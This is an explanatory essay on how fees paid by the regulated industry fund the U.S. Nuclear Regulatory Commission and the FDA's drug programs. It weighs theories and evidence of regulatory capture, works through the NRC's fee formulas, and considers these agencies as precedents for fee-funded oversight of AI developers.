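# Industry fees for safety regulators: nuclear and drug regulation as precedents for AI oversight

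## Who pays for regulators, and what capture means

In regulation, a user fee is a charge that a firm must pay to the agency that regulates it, to help cover the agency's costs. Two American safety regulators depend heavily on such fees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, and the drug centers of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decide which medicines companies may sell. Supporters argue that fees pay for staff whom taxpayers would not have funded. Critics suspect that an agency comes to serve whoever pays it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in *Designing and Implementing Federal User Fees* (2015) that an agency may appear to favor a business over the public because of the fees that business pays. Some proposals for overseeing artificial intelligence would have AI developers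 pay similar fees, so the record of these two agencies is relevant to those proposals.

### The two agencies

The NRC regulates power reactors, research reactors, the plants that make nuclear fuel, and radioactive materials in hospitals, universities and industry. It writes rules, issues licenses, inspects licensees and penalizes violations. Up to five commissioners, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, run the agency. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counted 94 licensed power reactors at 54 sites, which generate about a fifth of the country's electricity. Even a reactor with a clean record gets thousands of hours of inspection, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. A needlessly slow NRC holds back a low-carbon source of power, while a lax one can allow an accident like the one at Fukushima in March 2011.

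Kiyoshi Kurokawa chaired the Japanese parliament's inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima accident. In *Examining Regulatory Capture*, Kurokawa and Ninomiya (2018) recount that Japan's main nuclear regulator told operators to check their plants against new earthquake guidelines, but no law required them to upgrade old reactors. TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima plant, submitted interim reports in 2009 that showed very limited earthquake protection at four units. It then postponed its own deadline for the final report from June 2009 to January 2016, and the regulator tacitly agreed. A separate advisory body wrote safety guidelines that ignored the possibility of a long power failure at a plant, and a power failure set off the chain of events in 2011. Kurokawa and Ninomiya blame industry lobbying and the regulator's place inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power, neither of which depended on fees.

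At the FDA, the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research handles most medicines, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research handles vaccines and other biological products. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA accepts its evidence that the drug is safe and effective. After approval, the agency watches for harms that the trials missed, since patients vary more than trial participants. The agency can fail by approving a harmful drug, by noticing the harm too late, or by keeping a useful drug from patients who need it. France replaced its drug regulator after the scandal over Mediator, a diabetes drug that damaged patients' heart valves.

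### Where the money comes from

Federal agencies may spend money, whether it comes from taxes or fees, only if a law allows it. An appropriation is an act of Congress that gives this permission. The table gives amounts for fiscal year 2026 in millions of dollars. The FDA figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026), and the NRC figures come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*.

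| Program | Total | From taxes | From fees | Fee share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, human foods | 1,185 | 1,171 | 13 | 1% |
| FDA, human drugs | 2,498 | 685 | 1,813 | 73% |
| FDA, biologics | 601 | 259 | 342 | 57% |
| NRC, whole agency | 971 | 153 | 819 | 84% |

Taxes, rather than fees from food companies, pay for almost all of the FDA's foods program, and Congress decides each year how much the program gets. Drug companies pay for nearly three quarters of the FDA's human drugs program, but Congress still sets both the tax money and the amount of fees the agency may collect and spend through the FDA's annual appropriation. The NRC also needs an appropriation, which the government then offsets with the fees the NRC collects.

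Some regulators can spend the fees they collect without an annual appropriation, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charges the national banks it supervises. This protects an agency from budget fights in Congress, but it also removes a yearly occasion for elected officials to ask what the agency is doing. The Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* records the complaint that fees can escape regular congressional scrutiny. In a 2013 review, GAO treated fee design as a balance between an agency's flexibility and congressional control. A high fee share therefore does not determine who controls an agency. Industry provides most of the money for both the FDA's drug program and the bank supervisor, but only the drug program needs Congress's permission each year to spend it.

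The word "user" can mislead here, because a company that runs a reactor cannot decline inspection the way a visitor can decline to enter a national park. Under the definition in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Rules and Practices Concerning User Fees and Other Nonrevenue Collections*, federal budget rules allow an agency to charge a class of firms simply because it regulates them, as long as there is a reasonable connection between the payers and the work.

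The fees are meant to pay for regulatory capacity, which is the staff, expertise, information and time a regulator has to do its job. An agency can gain capacity and still favor the companies that pay it, so evidence that fees paid for more staff does not rule out capture.

### What capture means

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. His article is the usual starting point for the idea of capture, although the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. In Stigler's account, firms most want the state to protect them from new rivals. A cash subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, while a license requirement or a quota keeps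 them out. Stigler used this to explain why American oil refiners wanted import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. He also cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

Stigler also tested his theory statistically, using the weight limits that 48 states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where more of the highways had good surfaces. Stigler took the pattern as a sign that organized interests had influenced the limits. But a state that cared only about the public would also allow heavier trucks on stronger roads, and Stigler himself listed the public's worry about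 road damage among his considerations.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to inferring that a rule exists for the sake of whoever gained from it. Almost any rule moves money from one group to another, so someone nearly always gains. An industry may gain by accident, through an official's mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. For example, the economist Sam Peltzman notes that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far better than small ones can (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). The requirement therefore favors large companies, but it may still be good for patients.

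Carpenter and Moss reserve the word for something narrower. In their definition, capture occurs when regulation repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward the interests of the regulated industry, and does so because the industry meant it to and acted to bring it about. Anyone who alleges capture then has three things to show:

- an account of the public interest that is definite enough for someone else to prove it wrong;
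- a shift of policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to name and defend a standard of the public interest, but they do not pick one themselves. This demand is harder to meet than it looks, because the same decision can be judged by different standards. In January 2025, in response to a new law, the NRC adopted a mission statement under which it protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology, through efficient licensing among other things. If the agency now cut its inspection hours, an observer who judged it by radiation risk alone might see a retreat, while one who judged it by the new mission might see the agency doing its job.

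Deliberate action is the part of capture that accusers most often leave unproven. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. Olney wrote that the commission would take the railroads' view more and more as it grew older. Scholars quoted the letter for decades as proof of capture, but it proves only that one man with a stake in the outcome expected capture, not that the commission went on to act as he predicted.

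This is a strict test, and Carpenter and Moss concede that it will miss some real cases. Firms seldom write down an intention to weaken a safety rule. Intent is even harder to trace when officials have absorbed an industry's outlook over years of contact and sincerely believe they are serving the public. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this process cultural capture. It is therefore safest to treat a charge of capture that fails the test as unproven rather than false.

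The firms Stigler described wanted more regulation, of a kind that would hurt their competitors. Carpenter and Moss add a second form, corrosive capture, in which organized firms make regulation weaker than the legislature intended or than the public interest requires. The rules may get looser, or they may stay on the books while inspectors stop enforcing them. Fukushima fits this description much better than it fits Stigler's. Moss and Carpenter judge in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book, that pressure to weaken regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to extend it. Repeal may help the public where firms have used regulation to shut out rivals, but it would give firms that wanted less regulation what they were seeking.

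Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the loss that capture causes. If B − K − C stays above some minimum, which can be zero, they call capture "weak", meaning the public gets less than it should but is still better off than with no regulation. Below that minimum, capture is "strong", and the public would do better to scrap or replace the arrangement. If a regulation brings benefits of 100 at a cost of 40, a loss of 20 to capture leaves a net gain of 40, while a loss of 70 leaves the public 10 worse off than with no regulation. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture rare. Whether an agency's fees were a mistake therefore depends on what it would have achieved without them, and proof of some industry influence would not be enough to show that they were.

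### Speed, leniency and agenda

Arguments about fees often confuse three effects. Fees may make an agency faster. They may make it more lenient, so that it approves products on weaker evidence or overlooks faults it used to penalize. Or they may change its agenda, the work it chooses to do or has the money to do.

Suppose a drug application waits twelve months in a queue and then takes reviewers eight months to assess. Fees pay for more reviewers, the queue disappears, and the company gets its answer in eight months instead of twenty. The reviewers still spend the same number of hours on the same data and turn down the same drugs. The company gains, and so do patients whom the drug helps. Policy has not moved away from the public interest, so this is not capture, however hard the company lobbied for the fees. But the agency could also have saved the twelve months by keeping its old staff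 and no longer checking the company's analyses. Approval times would be the same in both cases, so an evaluator would have to compare the decisions themselves and what happened to patients afterwards.

At least some of the FDA's increase in speed was the harmless kind. In the National Academies' *Resources for the Drug Safety System*, an Institute of Medicine committee credited much of the steep fall in approval times after 1992 to the larger staff that drug fees paid for. The committee was much less happy about the agency's agenda. In the first two five-year rounds of the program, the law did not let the FDA spend fee money on monitoring drugs after approval, and the third round allowed it only within narrow limits. Between 1996 and 2004, the staff that fees supported for reviewing new drugs grew from 600 to 1,320 full-time equivalents, while the office that watched for harms in drugs already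 on sale grew from 52 to 90. Even if every approval in those years was correct, the agency was badly placed to notice when a drug on the market was hurting people. Whether that imbalance amounts to capture depends on who wanted the limits on fee money and why, which cannot be determined from staffing figures.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, notes that most commentators on AI use "capture" in Stigler's sense. They fear that leading companies will back strict rules, such as licensing requirements, to keep out new rivals. In the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held with AI policy experts in early 2024, most of the experts did not think that the industry had already captured American policy, but most were concerned about the corrosive kind of capture, which would leave weak rules or none. Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting as a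 channel of industry influence. Wei and colleagues also observe that regulators need some things from the industry, above all technical expertise and information about what companies are building. An agency with its own funding could hire some of that expertise, and AI developers are an obvious source of funding. The question is whether their fees would give the agency capacity it could not otherwise get, whether they would make it more lenient or narrow what it looks at, and how far the outcome depends on the terms of the fee.

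## Theory: when a payer gains influence and when it does not

A company that pays an agency gains influence over it only if the agency's money depends on how it treats the company. A learner who pays for a driving test has no influence over the examiner, because the test center keeps the money whether the learner passes or fails. Learners would have influence if they could go to a rival center, or if they voted every five years on whether the fee should continue. Regulatory fees differ in the same way, so theory gives several predictions about them, some of which conflict.

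### Capture without fees

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (a 1988 working paper, published as a journal article in 1991), Laffont and Tirole list five ways for an industry to influence its regulator. It can pay bribes, offer the prospect of a job, cultivate friendships, refrain from criticizing the agency in public, or work through elected officials whose campaigns it helps to finance. The list does not include funding the agency's budget. An industry can use all five even when its regulator is funded entirely by taxes, so signs of industry influence at a fee-funded agency do not show that the fees caused it.

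The model has three parties: Congress, an agency and a monopoly. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high, and Congress does not. The agency investigates and learns the firm's costs with probability p. If it finds that costs are low, it can tell Congress, which will then leave the firm no excess profit, or it can pretend that it found nothing. It cannot invent evidence. A low-cost firm will therefore pay the agency to stay silent, up to the excess profit it would otherwise lose. But a favor worth $1 to an official costs the firm more than $1.

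Suppose the agency's silence is worth $10 million to the firm, and each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the firm $2. The firm can then offer the agency benefits worth at most $5 million. Congress can keep the agency honest by paying it $5 million more for a report that reveals the firm's costs than for one that reveals nothing. Congress can also make silence less valuable to the firm by setting contract terms under which a low-cost firm gains less from hiding its costs. In the model, Congress does some of each.

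Laffont and Tirole treat p as depending on the agency's budget for investigation, so fees that pay for more investigators raise the chance of finding the truth. Their equations imply that a higher p never leaves society worse off, even after Congress has paid for the agency's honesty. But if the firm could withhold the fee, it could also use it as a cheap, legal way to reward silence. If a dollar for the agency cost the firm only a dollar, Congress would have to pay $10 million instead of $5 million for the same honesty.

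The model concerns a monopoly's prices rather than safety, and it assumes that Congress serves the public, which Laffont and Tirole call an oversimplification. One of their results still applies to safety regulation. A group has more power when it wants information hidden than when it wants it known, because the agency can help it by hiding information. A drug company wants the FDA to see the evidence if its drug is good, and to miss some of it if the drug is dangerous. If capture works this way, it should appear more in overlooked harms than in quick approvals of good products.

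### The power to withhold or renew

Payers influence an agency most directly when they can withhold the fee. They can do this only if the fee requires their consent, in law or in practice. They must also be willing to lose what the fee buys, and officials must believe that strict decisions make payers more likely to refuse to pay.

Congress has to renew the FDA's drug fees every five years, after the agency and the industry have negotiated over them. Some FDA staff told the National Academies committee they were uneasy about this. If a displeased industry helped end the fees and taxes did not replace them, the agency would have to cut staff. But drug companies would then face the old review queues again, so they seem unlikely to carry out such a threat. The committee described a milder and more plausible threat: if the FDA kept missing its deadlines, companies would push for different terms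 in the next round. A 2005 proposal by Zelenay, which the committee cites, would have removed the expiry date to weaken the industry's bargaining position.

### Illustration: what one step of strictness costs

The numbers here are invented. An agency gets A = $40 million a year from taxes and F = $60 million from fees, and r is the chance that Congress renews the fees. At the agency's current standards r is 0.95. If the agency becomes one step stricter, for instance by demanding an extra trial for some class of drugs, companies lobby less hard for renewal and r falls to 0.90. The expected budget is

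A + r × F

which is 40 + 0.95 × 60 = $97 million at current standards and 40 + 0.90 × 60 = $94 million at the stricter ones. The step costs the agency $3 million, which is the fall in r multiplied by F.

| Funding, in millions of dollars | Current standards | One step stricter | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 40, F = 60, renewal needs the payers' consent | 97 | 94 | 3 |
| A = 80, F = 20, renewal needs the payers' consent | 99 | 98 | 1 |
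| A = 40, F = 60, payers have no say | 97 | 97 | 0 |

Tax money does not enter the calculation of the loss, so it protects the agency only where it replaces fees, as in the second row. In the last row, the loss disappears because r no longer depends on strictness, even though r is still only 0.95. Uncertain funding weakens an agency but does not necessarily give the payers leverage. The risk that deadlock in Congress lets the fees lapse would make it hard to hire, but the agency could not reduce that risk by going easy on the companies.

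Fee renewal also affects a whole industry. When the FDA turns down one company's drug, that company's rivals may be pleased and have no reason to let the fees lapse over it. So the prospect of renewal should affect general policies, such as how much evidence the agency demands or how fast it promises to review applications, more than the verdict on any one product. With only two or three payers, this protection would largely disappear, since one angry company could put much of the budget at risk.

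The arithmetic assumes that the agency cares only about money. Officials also care about the agency's reputation, and one disaster can make them lose the trust of the public and of Congress. The extra step of strictness would offset the $3 million incentive if it lowered the chance of a $100 million loss from such a disaster by three percentage points. Reviewers are mostly scientists, doctors and engineers with professional standards of their own, and few of their salaries depend on whether they reject an application. Companies can challenge a refusal in court, and in many cases patients or residents can challenge a lax decision, so the agency has to be able to defend its reasoning on the evidence. Whether these forces outweigh the $3 million incentive cannot be determined from the model.

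### Earmarks and promises

A fee law can restrict the money to work that the payers want. The payers then don't have to threaten the agency, because it has no fee money for other work. But the restriction changes what the agency does only when other money is short. If Congress provides enough tax money to monitor drugs after approval, for example, limiting fees to the review of new drugs has little effect. The restriction is evidence of capture only if the payers sought it.

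The National Academies committee did not object in principle to deadlines for the FDA. Its main concern about drug fees was the "strings" on how the agency could spend them. The committee understood that fee programs at other agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, had no comparable requirements, though it had not studied them exhaustively. Such restrictions affect what an agency works on rather than how lenient it is.

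Promises attached to the money work differently, by changing where an agency puts its effort. An agency that promises to decide within ten months will work to meet that deadline, perhaps by taking effort from work that nobody measures. This does harm if missing the deadline has serious consequences for the agency and the new money does not pay for enough staff to meet it. Even then, a deadline does not obviously favor approval, because a reviewer who runs out of time can meet it by explaining why the agency cannot approve the drug yet. Deadlines cause leniency only if reviewers find it harder to refuse a drug than to approve it, perhaps because a refusal takes more work to justify or brings more complaints.

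### Choosing another regulator, and frequent contact

Some firms can take their fee to a different agency, as American savings institutions once could. This gives a single firm leverage that it does not get from the renewal of an industry-wide fee. The firm has this leverage only if the law lets it choose between at least two regulators, one is more lenient than the other, and the agency it leaves loses the fee.

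Regulators of the same business can differ a good deal in strictness. *Inconsistent Regulators* studied state-chartered American banks, where state and federal supervisors take turns at the same bank on a fixed schedule. The banks could not pick their supervisor, so the comparison does not reflect lenient supervisors attracting weak banks. Federal supervisors downgraded a bank's rating about twice as often as state ones. A bank free to choose would have had good reason to prefer the state, but drug companies and reactor owners have no such choice.

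Frequent contact with firms could lead to what Kwak calls cultural capture, even if the regulator's funding were secure. But a regulator has to talk to the firms it inspects, whoever pays for the inspection, so fees matter here only if they create extra contact, such as negotiations over the fee or meetings that the fee pays for. The bank research gives some reason for caution about this sort of explanation. *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* reports that the researchers found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. State supervisors cared more about the local economy than federal ones did, and the two differed in staff and money. Fees that pay for more staff could therefore make a regulator stricter, if thin resources can make it lenient.

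### Compulsory fees and steady money

When the law sets a fee by formula and gives the payer no way to refuse it, the payer has no more leverage than a taxpayer. A company that owes $5 million a year owes the same amount whether its last inspection was harsh or mild. Many regulators collect money in roughly this way. In 2021 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed regulators of industries such as energy, water and transport. Its *Financial resources* reports that half of the 57 that answered were funded by fees alone, and that most fee-funded regulators charged firms periodically according to revenue or activity. The OECD considers the terms of funding, such as who decides the budget and for how long, at least as important as its source.

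Compulsory fees still leave the agency dependent on the industry in one way, because its revenue can fall when the industry shrinks. Fee-funded regulators in the survey named an industry downturn as a main threat to their funding. An agency that charges each plant a fixed sum loses money when a plant closes, so it might hesitate to close one. Congress can prevent this loss by letting the agency raise the remaining firms' fees to make up the difference, but those firms then have a reason to complain about the total collected.

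Tax funding also lets Congress control an agency. Kruly (2013) describes in *Self-Funding and Agency Independence* how Congress can cut an agency's funding, attach conditions to its appropriation, or merely threaten cuts until it changes course. These are politically easier than passing a law that changes the agency's powers. An industry with allies on the relevant committee can therefore punish a tax-funded regulator without paying it anything. Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, complained that "all too many times Congress has held the SEC captive" by threatening its funding when constituents disliked a rule.

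Suppose that each step of strictness by the same invented agency adds ten percentage points to the chance that Congress cuts the agency's tax money by a fifth. If the agency's whole budget of $100 million comes from taxes, its expected loss from each step is 0.10 × $20 million = $2 million. If $40 million comes from taxes and $60 million from a compulsory industry fee that Congress does not control each year, the expected loss is 0.10 × $8 million = $0.8 million. In this example, the fee makes the agency freer to be strict with the industry that pays it.

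The last assumption is important, but it does not hold for the NRC or the FDA, which need Congress's permission each year to spend their fees. As Kruly recounts, the designers of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created in 2010, avoided this yearly approval by giving the bureau a share of the Federal Reserve's earnings, up to a cap, so that a later and less friendly Congress could not weaken it through the annual budget. This exemption from yearly approval protected the bureau, which was not funded by fees on the firms it regulates.

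That exemption also reduces congressional scrutiny. Metzger (2011), in *Designing Agency Independence*, remarks that how to make an agency independent depends on what it should be independent from. The Academy for Educational Development's *Comparative Study of Regulatory Fiscal Autonomy Around the World* (2013) recommends mixed funding. Yet in the OECD survey, 41 percent of regulators with mixed funding said they had been short of money in the previous five years, considerably more than among those with a single source. The OECD warns that this is only a correlation, but it gives some reason to doubt that two sources are safer than one. A possible explanation is that each payer leaves the shortfall to the other.

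### Paying by the hour

The channels described so far mostly push an agency toward doing less, but hourly fees could push it toward doing too much. This reasoning goes back to the economist William Niskanen, who assumed in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) that officials want the largest budget they can get, since salary, power and reputation all grow with it. In this model, an agency offers its sponsor, usually a legislature, a whole program for a lump sum, take it or leave it.

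In Niskanen's worked example, an extra unit of output is worth 200 − Q, where Q is the amount already produced, and the average cost per unit is 75 + 0.25Q. A competitive industry would produce 100 units. The agency produces about 167, where the program's total cost equals its total value. The last unit adds 158 to the total cost and is worth 33. The agency has no idle staff for an auditor to find, but the losses on the extra units cancel everything consumers gained from the earlier ones.

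Niskanen's model covers agencies funded by lump-sum budgets. He left agencies that sell part of their output by the unit, such as the post office, for later work. But a license applicant is much like the sponsor in his model. Suppose a license is worth $50 million to a company and the agency charges $300 an hour. The company would pay for more than 160,000 hours of review before abandoning its application, even if reviewers had found nearly every fault in the first 20,000. This leads to too much review only if the agency can keep and spend the extra money, officials want a bigger budget, and nobody else limits the hours. The NRC does not fit the first condition well, because Congress sets its total budget in advance.

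Critics of Niskanen doubted that agencies have so much power over their sponsors. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, pointed out that the result holds only if the agency can extract the full value of every unit from its sponsor. Miller and Moe, in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, showed that an agency that wants a bigger budget need not overproduce if the legislature bargains with it. These objections apply less to a lone applicant, who has little to bargain with, than to Congress or an industry association. Reviews can also be long because the public blames officials for accidents far more readily than for delays, which encourages caution however the agency is funded.

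Niskanen's remedy was competition between agencies, with the legislature moving work to whichever agency performed better. Competition carries a different risk when firms choose their own regulator, because a firm may prefer the agency that scrutinizes it less.

### What the evidence could show

Several of these mechanisms predict faster approvals, and the FDA acquired fees and deadlines together, so it is hard to tell the mechanisms apart from approval speed alone. More detailed data make this easier, as do comparisons between fee-funded work and similar tax-funded work.

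| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal | The agency relaxes general standards or makes new concessions as the expiry date nears | Standards hold steady through the cycle |
| Earmarks | Staff numbers grow in work that fees may pay for and stagnate elsewhere, at the payers' request | Taxes fill the gap, or Congress imposed the limits against the payers' wishes |
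| Promises | Decisions bunch before deadlines, and products approved then cause more harm | Decisions come sooner and later harm does not rise |
| Choice of regulator | Firms move to the more lenient agency, and agencies relax to keep them | Firms stay put, or the stricter agency keeps its standards when they leave |
| Contact | Officials adopt priorities that companies raised in meetings the fee created | Tax-funded officials with as little outside contact adopt the same priorities |
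| Compulsory fee | Decisions stay the same when a fee replaces taxes | Decisions become more lenient with the same staff and rules |
| Steady money | Tax-funded programs suffer cuts after strict decisions, and fee-funded ones do not | Congress cuts both kinds alike |
| Hourly billing | Hours per application rise where the agency keeps the money, without turning up more faults | Hours rise just as much where the budget is fixed |

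## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers its budget

The NRC's fees are compulsory and, unlike the FDA's drug fees, have no expiry date. The NRC charges service fees, mostly by the hour, for work on a single company's application or plant. It also charges annual fees, which spread its remaining costs over its licensees. Congress sets the agency's budget each year, and the two fees must cover all of it except the cost of work that taxpayers fund by law.

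### The fee statutes

Service fees go back to the Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952, which encourages federal agencies to charge identifiable recipients, such as companies applying for licenses, the full cost of serving them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to charge annual fees for work with no single recipient, such as research and rule-writing, only in fiscal 1987. By then Congress had imposed a duty of fee recovery, which requires an agency to collect a set share of its budget from the firms it regulates. The table follows the history in the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-100*.

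| Fiscal years | Share of the budget to recover |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 33% |
| 1988–1990 | 45% |
| 1991–2000 | about 100%, less exclusions |
| 2001–2005 | 98%, falling by two points a year to 90% |
| 2006–2020 | about 90%, less exclusions |
| 2021 onward | about 100%, less a longer list of exclusions |

The largest increase in the share of its budget that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers through fees came in 1990. The share was about to drop back to 33 percent, and in August the agency published annual fees on that basis. According to the NRC's 1991 fee rule, this meant recovering $157 million of a proposed $475 million budget. In November the President signed the *Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990*, a deficit-reduction law that roughly tripled the industry's bill by requiring the NRC to recover its whole budget except money from a separate fund for nuclear waste.

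The idea that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission should recover about 100 percent of its budget through fees came from the White House. The Commission drafted a bill in 1990 that proposed this "in accordance with the President's request". A President's request for much higher fees is weak evidence of the deliberate industry action that Carpenter and Moss's test requires. Reactor owners may have gained influence later, but they do not seem to have designed the arrangement.

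The *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act* (NEIMA) of January 2019 replaced the 1990 provision with the current formula, which took effect in fiscal 2021. Each year the NRC must collect in fees, as nearly as practicable, its total budget minus the budget for listed "excluded activities". One stated purpose was to protect existing licensees from unfair fees when the agency misjudged its workload or other reactors closed early. The act also limits how the NRC may spend some of its money.

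The required recovery rate rose from 90 to 100 percent, but the exclusions grew as well, so taxpayers now cover a slightly larger share of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget than they did in 2015. The agency's *Revision of Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2015* (2015) set a target of recovering $895.5 million of a $1,015.3 million appropriation, or 88 percent. In fiscal 2026, the agency must recover 84 percent of its total budget.

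The ADVANCE Act, which the U.S. Congress passed as part of *Public Law 118-67* (2024), excluded more costs from the fees starting in October 2025. It removed international work from the fees, cut the hourly rate for companies seeking to license advanced reactors, and shifted the cost of reviewing certain sites for demonstration reactors to taxpayers. *Senate Report 118-182* argued that public funding for some licensing work would attract private investment and bring wider public benefits.

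### From the budget to a reactor's bill

The NRC recalculates its fees every year in a public rule. For fiscal 2026, it started from a budget of $971.5 million and subtracted the excluded activities and the service fees it expected to bill. It set annual fees to recover the remainder, after a small correction for invoices that licensees pay in a different year. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and some totals differ slightly because of rounding.

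| Step | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 944.1 | 971.5 |
| Less excluded activities | −137.1 | −152.6 |
| Amount to recover | 807.0 | 818.9 |
| Less expected service fees | −205.4 | −188.2 |
| Left for annual fees | 601.6 | 630.7 |
| Correction for late payments | +1.8 | −0.1 |
| Annual fees | 603.4 | 630.6 |

Service fees of $188.2 million and annual fees of $630.6 million total $818.8 million. About $7 million of this comes from other federal agencies that hold NRC licenses, such as the Department of Energy, and the rest from companies and other non-federal licensees.

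The NRC then sorts licensees into classes and assigns each class the cost of regulating it. Power reactors account for $682.4 million of the budget. The agency expects to bill $158.6 million of that as service fees. After it adds the reactors' share of the costs of regulating nuclear transport and low-level waste, $527.6 million remains. It divides this equally among 95 reactors, one more than the year before because the Palisades plant in Michigan returned to operating status. Each reactor therefore owes an annual fee of

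$527.6 million ÷ 95 = $5.554 million

and a further $325,000 toward the regulation of spent fuel storage and decommissioning, for a total of $5.879 million.

The agency uses different formulas for other classes. For the eight plants that process or enrich nuclear fuel, it weights each type of plant by the effort its safety and security rules require, and the largest fee is $5.827 million. About 2,200 users of radioactive materials together pay $47.3 million. For example, a company that uses radioactive sources to X-ray welds pays $34,300. Fees for small businesses are capped at a fixed amount.

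A reactor's annual fee does not depend on its inspection record, although an owner under investigation pays service fees for many of the extra inspection hours. One reactor's annual bill is only about 0.6 percent of the NRC's budget, so no single plant matters much to the agency's finances.

### The hourly rate

The NRC sets its hourly rate by dividing its costs by the hours that its reviewers and inspectors are likely to work:

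hourly rate = (direct salaries + program support + agency support) ÷ (direct staff × productive hours per person)

Direct staff carry out the agency's core work, such as reviewing applications and inspecting plants. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *FY 2026 Proposed Fee Rule Work Papers*, program support covers direct staff's supervisors, assistants and travel. Agency support covers shared costs such as computers, personnel management, the commissioners' offices and the inspector general. The formula excludes contractors who work on a particular review, because the agency generally bills applicants for them separately.

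A full-time employee is paid for 2,087 hours a year, but leave, training and office administration take up some of them. The work papers count 2.115 million hours of mission work out of 2.98 million hours in all, so

2,087 × 2.115 ÷ 2.98 = 1,481 productive hours.

The final rule for fiscal 2026 raised the rate from $318 to $337. The agency counts its staff in full-time equivalents, each equal to one staff-year of work.

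| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct salaries | $380.5m | $361.3m | −5.0% |
| Program support | $121.5m | $115.3m | −5.1% |
| Agency support | $313.8m | $312.3m | −0.5% |
| Total cost | $815.8m | $788.9m | −3.3% |
| Direct staff (full-time equivalents) | 1,703.3 | 1,582.1 | −7.1% |
| Productive hours per person | 1,507 | 1,481 | −1.7% |
| Total hours | 2,566,873 | 2,343,090 | −8.7% |
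| Hourly rate | $318 | $337 | +5.9% |

The rate went up because hours fell faster than costs. The agency expected to have about 121 fewer direct staff, mainly because of resignations, many under the federal government's deferred resignation program. Part of the drop is an accounting change, since the ADVANCE Act removed staff who work on international matters from the calculation. Productive hours per person also fell, partly because the pandemic years, when employees took less leave, were dropping out of the average.

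When a reviewer leaves, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission saves a salary but still has to pay for the building and the computer systems. Agency support cost about $122 per productive hour in fiscal 2025 and about $133 in fiscal 2026, which accounts for $11 of the $19 increase. One commenter on the proposed rule asked why these costs had hardly moved when staff numbers had fallen. The commission replied that the figures were right and that it has to pay for rent, security and information technology even with fewer staff.

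An application that takes 20,000 hours to review now costs $6.74 million instead of $6.36 million. Staff cuts save an applicant money only if they reduce the hours spent on its application by more than the rate goes up. The cuts may also make the applicant wait longer.

### Why extra billing does not enlarge the budget

Since Congress fixes the total, service fees and annual fees work like two ends of a seesaw. Suppose the NRC finished its reviews faster and billed $20 million less in service fees, which is about 59,000 hours at $337. In millions of dollars:

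| | Fee rule for fiscal 2026 | With $20 million less in service fees |
|---|---|---|
| Service fees | 188.2 | 168.2 |
| Annual fees | 630.6 | 650.6 |
| All fees | 818.8 | 818.8 |
| The NRC's budget | 971.5 | 971.5 |

Applicants would save $20 million, and licensees as a group would pay $20 million more in annual fees, so the agency's budget would stay the same. If power reactors paid the whole amount, each would owe about $210,000 more.

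Something close to this happened in fiscal 2026. Expected service fees fell by $17.2 million, while the amount left for annual fees rose by $29.1 million. The drop in service fees explains part of that increase, and the remaining $11.9 million came from a rise in the total that the NRC had to recover. The agency gave three main reasons for the lower billing to power reactors. Its staff had learned to review license renewals in far fewer hours, they had completed a large review of a small reactor design by the company NuScale, and a government shutdown had interrupted billable work.

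The fee rule removes most of the agency's incentive to stretch out its reviews, a risk that Niskanen's reasoning suggested for an agency paid by the hour. If a reviewer spends an extra thousand hours on an application, that changes who pays but doesn't give the agency more to spend that year. A weaker incentive may survive, because a heavy workload this year could help justify a larger request to Congress next year. Congress can refuse, though, and one cannot tell from the fee rule alone how often a heavy workload leads to a larger budget.

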